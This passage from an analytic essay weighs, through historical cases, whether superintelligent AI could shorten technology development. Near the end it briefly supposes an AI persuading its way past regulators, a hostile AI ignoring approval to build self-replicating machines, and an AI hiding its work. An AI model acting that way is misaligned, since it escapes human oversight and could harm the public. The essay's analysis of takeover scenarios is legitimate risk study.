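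Attempts to build with single atoms on diamond ran into a different problem, which was getting clear images of the surface. In the 2000s, theorists designed a germanium-tipped tool to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool failed four times out of five in one simulation but worked every time in a later, more elaborate one. Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham began experiments on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope's tip kept losing its shape, and the group had to move it to a metal sample and back to repair it. Without clearer images, they could not test which simulation was right.

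Solid electrolytes are the strongest evidence against the claim that greater intelligence would have removed the delays. Lithium needles got through tiny cracks in stiff ceramics, though theory had suggested that the ceramics would stop them. A better theorist might have suspected a problem, because Alan Griffith had explained in 1921 that such cracks make glass far weaker than its chemical bonds would suggest. But it is much harder to predict how small the cracks must be for a cell to charge safely when nobody has made the ceramic yet. That depends on how the factory makes the ceramic, so someone has to make some and test it.

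### Finding a way around the slow step

Carl Bosch's two-layer ammonia reactor best supports the idea that a clever designer can avoid a problem without solving it. It is close to the last method on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, since it worked however badly hydrogen damaged the lining. But Bosch did not know which problem to avoid until two tubes had burst.

Moriarty's group also found a way around the problem by moving from diamond to silicon, where the tip is easier to repair. They used the tip to mechanically operate a switch on the silicon surface. This was progress, though still far from assembling a machine.

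A designer can also choose parts that are easy to predict. Yudkowsky says his argument never required a superintelligence to predict how every natural protein folds, only how a few would fold that it had chosen because their folding was predictable. Others in the discussion of *Making Nanobots* compare this to bridges, which engineers build stronger than their calculations require. The same argument partly answers AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, which points out that no intelligence can recover information that chaos has made unpredictable, because engineers can often build something that works without that information.

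Perovskite solar cells are the most difficult case for this claim, because the slow step is years of operation, which is what the buyer is paying for. Manufacturers already rely on accelerated ageing. Running many unreliable tests at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, reduces random error, so testing a hundred times as many cells makes the random error in the average ten times smaller. But if the heat used to speed up ageing destroys every cell before a slower reaction becomes detectable, all the tests will be wrong in the same way.

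More careful measurement might do better. A panel that loses half a percent of its output a year loses about 0.04% in a month, and a precise enough instrument could detect that loss, or the first traces of the chemicals the decay produces. This would work well if panels aged steadily, but it would miss faults that start late or speed up, as the fading of lithium–sulfur cells does.

Another option is to make the lifetime matter less, as GCL does by wiring the perovskite and silicon separately. This protects the buyer from part of the loss but doesn't show how long the perovskite will last.

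### Removing the institutional waiting

Efficient gas turbines are the clearest evidence against the claim that intelligence removes institutional delay. Manufacturers were already selling them when European rules restricted the fuel they burned, so better engineering could not have helped. The first coronavirus vaccines are also evidence against the claim, since Moderna's was quick mainly because the government paid for overlapping stages and the disease was spreading fast.

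Imatinib is the best evidence that greater intelligence would have removed the delays, because a drug that works so well needs a much smaller trial and less time in review. If greater intelligence produced more drugs like that, regulators would often have less trial data to wait for. But imatinib's manufacturer also delayed it while considering whether a drug for such a rare disease would be profitable.

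A capable AI might also be good at persuasion. Brian Druker helped keep imatinib in development by lobbying his contacts at the company, and one reply to *Contra EY* suggests that an AI could get past regulations and high costs more easily than an ordinary firm. None of the case histories shows whether persuasion would work on a larger scale.

Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would obey the law, including the rules on clinical trials. *Preparing for Launch*, from the innovation policy think tank IFP, treats the delays as something for governments to fix. It calls the FDA's approval process "needlessly onerous" and reports that lead researchers on public grants spend almost half their time on paperwork. Governments could change the approval process and the paperwork requirements without help from AI.

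### Relativity, satellites and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to argue that a good thinker needs little data. They say that eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data, but that this did not delay science because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The point in the orbit closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about this excess for 56 years, since 1859, when Einstein explained it.

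The eight years are a little misleading. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about half the correct amount. German astronomers went to Crimea in 1914 to measure the bending during an eclipse, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained them. If they had succeeded, they would probably have found that Einstein was wrong. He corrected the figure himself in November 1915, when he completed the theory, and British astronomers confirmed the new figure in 1919. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because Einstein found his mistake by thinking.

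titotal disputes a more extreme claim. In a 2008 story, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Titotal replies that the evidence isn't in the picture. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a faint breeze would move them far more. (Titotal's own figure is about a tenth of that.) To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build special apparatus and shield it from the wind. Titotal agrees that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did, if it had the same measurements.

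Planets are unusually easy to reason about. They move through almost empty space under a single force, and by 1915 astronomers had followed them with telescopes for three centuries. A battery has many reactions happening at once, some of which depend on impurities or on the film left by earlier reactions. Physicists have known the equations that govern these reactions since the 1920s, yet in 2022 chemists still disagreed about why ethylene carbonate protects graphite and propylene carbonate does not. Much better calculation might settle that question, but the delay shows that a correct theory does not always yield useful predictions. A drug's effects on a patient are even harder to predict. Imatinib's developers knew a good deal about its target, but they learned from tests in dogs that the drug could damage the liver.

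Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the GPS satellites, which they say carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. The first test came in 1977 on the satellite NTS-2, whose controllers could switch on a relativity correction from the ground. They left it off for 20 days, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then turned it on. Preparing for both outcomes was a good plan because there were only two, and three weeks were enough to tell which was right. A drug can harm people in far more ways, and the company has to choose one molecule before it knows which harms will occur.

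In the Human Genome Project, people removed bottlenecks as they went. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, with most of the work done in a late rush. The rush came in 1999 and 2000, when new machines helped raise the share of the genome in the draft from about a tenth to nine-tenths in some 15 months. Even so, the project took 13 years, and the last 8% of the genome, much of it highly repetitive, was not complete until 2022.

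Sequencing suits this kind of speed-up because it repeats the same small task billions of times. Adding machines gets more of it done, and workers can check the results straight away. Screening catalysts and making small test cells for solar panels are similar. But adding machines does not shorten the wait for a solar panel to wear out or for a patient to relapse.

### Whether the past is a fair guide

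One objection to all these comparisons is that they record searches by small numbers of humans with limited money. *Contra EY* gives submarines 63 years, from 1800 to the first sinking of a warship in 1863, but a commenter replies that for much of that time nobody was under pressure to improve them. Similarly, few laboratories besides Nadrian Seeman's were working on DNA nanotechnology in the 1980s. Any fair estimate has to leave out the years when hardly anyone was trying, as well as any period when a compound lay dormant.

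Another commenter notes that people make many mistakes in their thinking, so they depend on constant testing. Suppose a design requires 100 independent decisions. A team that gets each one right 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting them all right, but a mind that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. This is a serious argument for the fast view, because a modest improvement in judgement could remove many rounds of trial and error. But it applies only when the available information is enough to settle a decision, and in 1980 it may not have been enough to choose between two nearly identical solvents.

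Some of the historical teams were well funded and in a hurry. BASF worked on its catalyst, its reactor and its hydrogen supply at the same time, and still needed four years. Toyota, Samsung and Volkswagen's partner QuantumScape have spent many years on solid-state batteries that are not yet in mass production. These cases are weak evidence of what a million tireless researchers could do, but they suggest that extra effort helps less once a project depends on factories and ageing tests.

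An AI could also speed up the physical work by directing human staff better or building automated laboratories. In that case, the definition of design-limited time is too strict, because it credits intelligence only with better predictions. But automated laboratories take time to build, and physical processes can be slow even in existing facilities. *Contra EY* quotes a comment that a computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that already exists.

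The other objection is that someone who doesn't want to sell anything can ignore the last milestone. A weapon does not need a warranty or a competitive price, and a hostile AI would not ask a regulator for approval. This makes a big difference for rechargeable lithium batteries, which took 19 years to get from the concept to Sony's reliable product but only five to get to Exxon's small cells. A lithium–sulfur battery that would be hopeless in a car was good enough for a record-breaking drone in 2008.

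No artificial molecular motor has clearly passed the second-to-last milestone, partly because simpler methods do the same jobs well enough, so the last milestone has not been the obstacle. An AI with its own purpose for such machines would not have that problem, and it might have thought of the 26-atom motor years before chemists did. But it would still have to get from a motor that turns in a flask to a machine that builds other machines.

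Such a machine would in some ways have to be more reliable than anything on sale, since no technician could repair it. If making a copy takes 10,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99% of the time, only 37% of the copies will be free of errors. The population can still grow if each machine attempts three copies before it wears out, since slightly more than one of them will be good on average. But someone has to get the error rate down to one in 10,000 first, which for a new kind of machine probably means building a lot of faulty ones.

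One commenter on *Contra EY* expects an AI to do research significantly faster than humans if people cooperate with it, but thinks having to hide its work "might be a big constraint".
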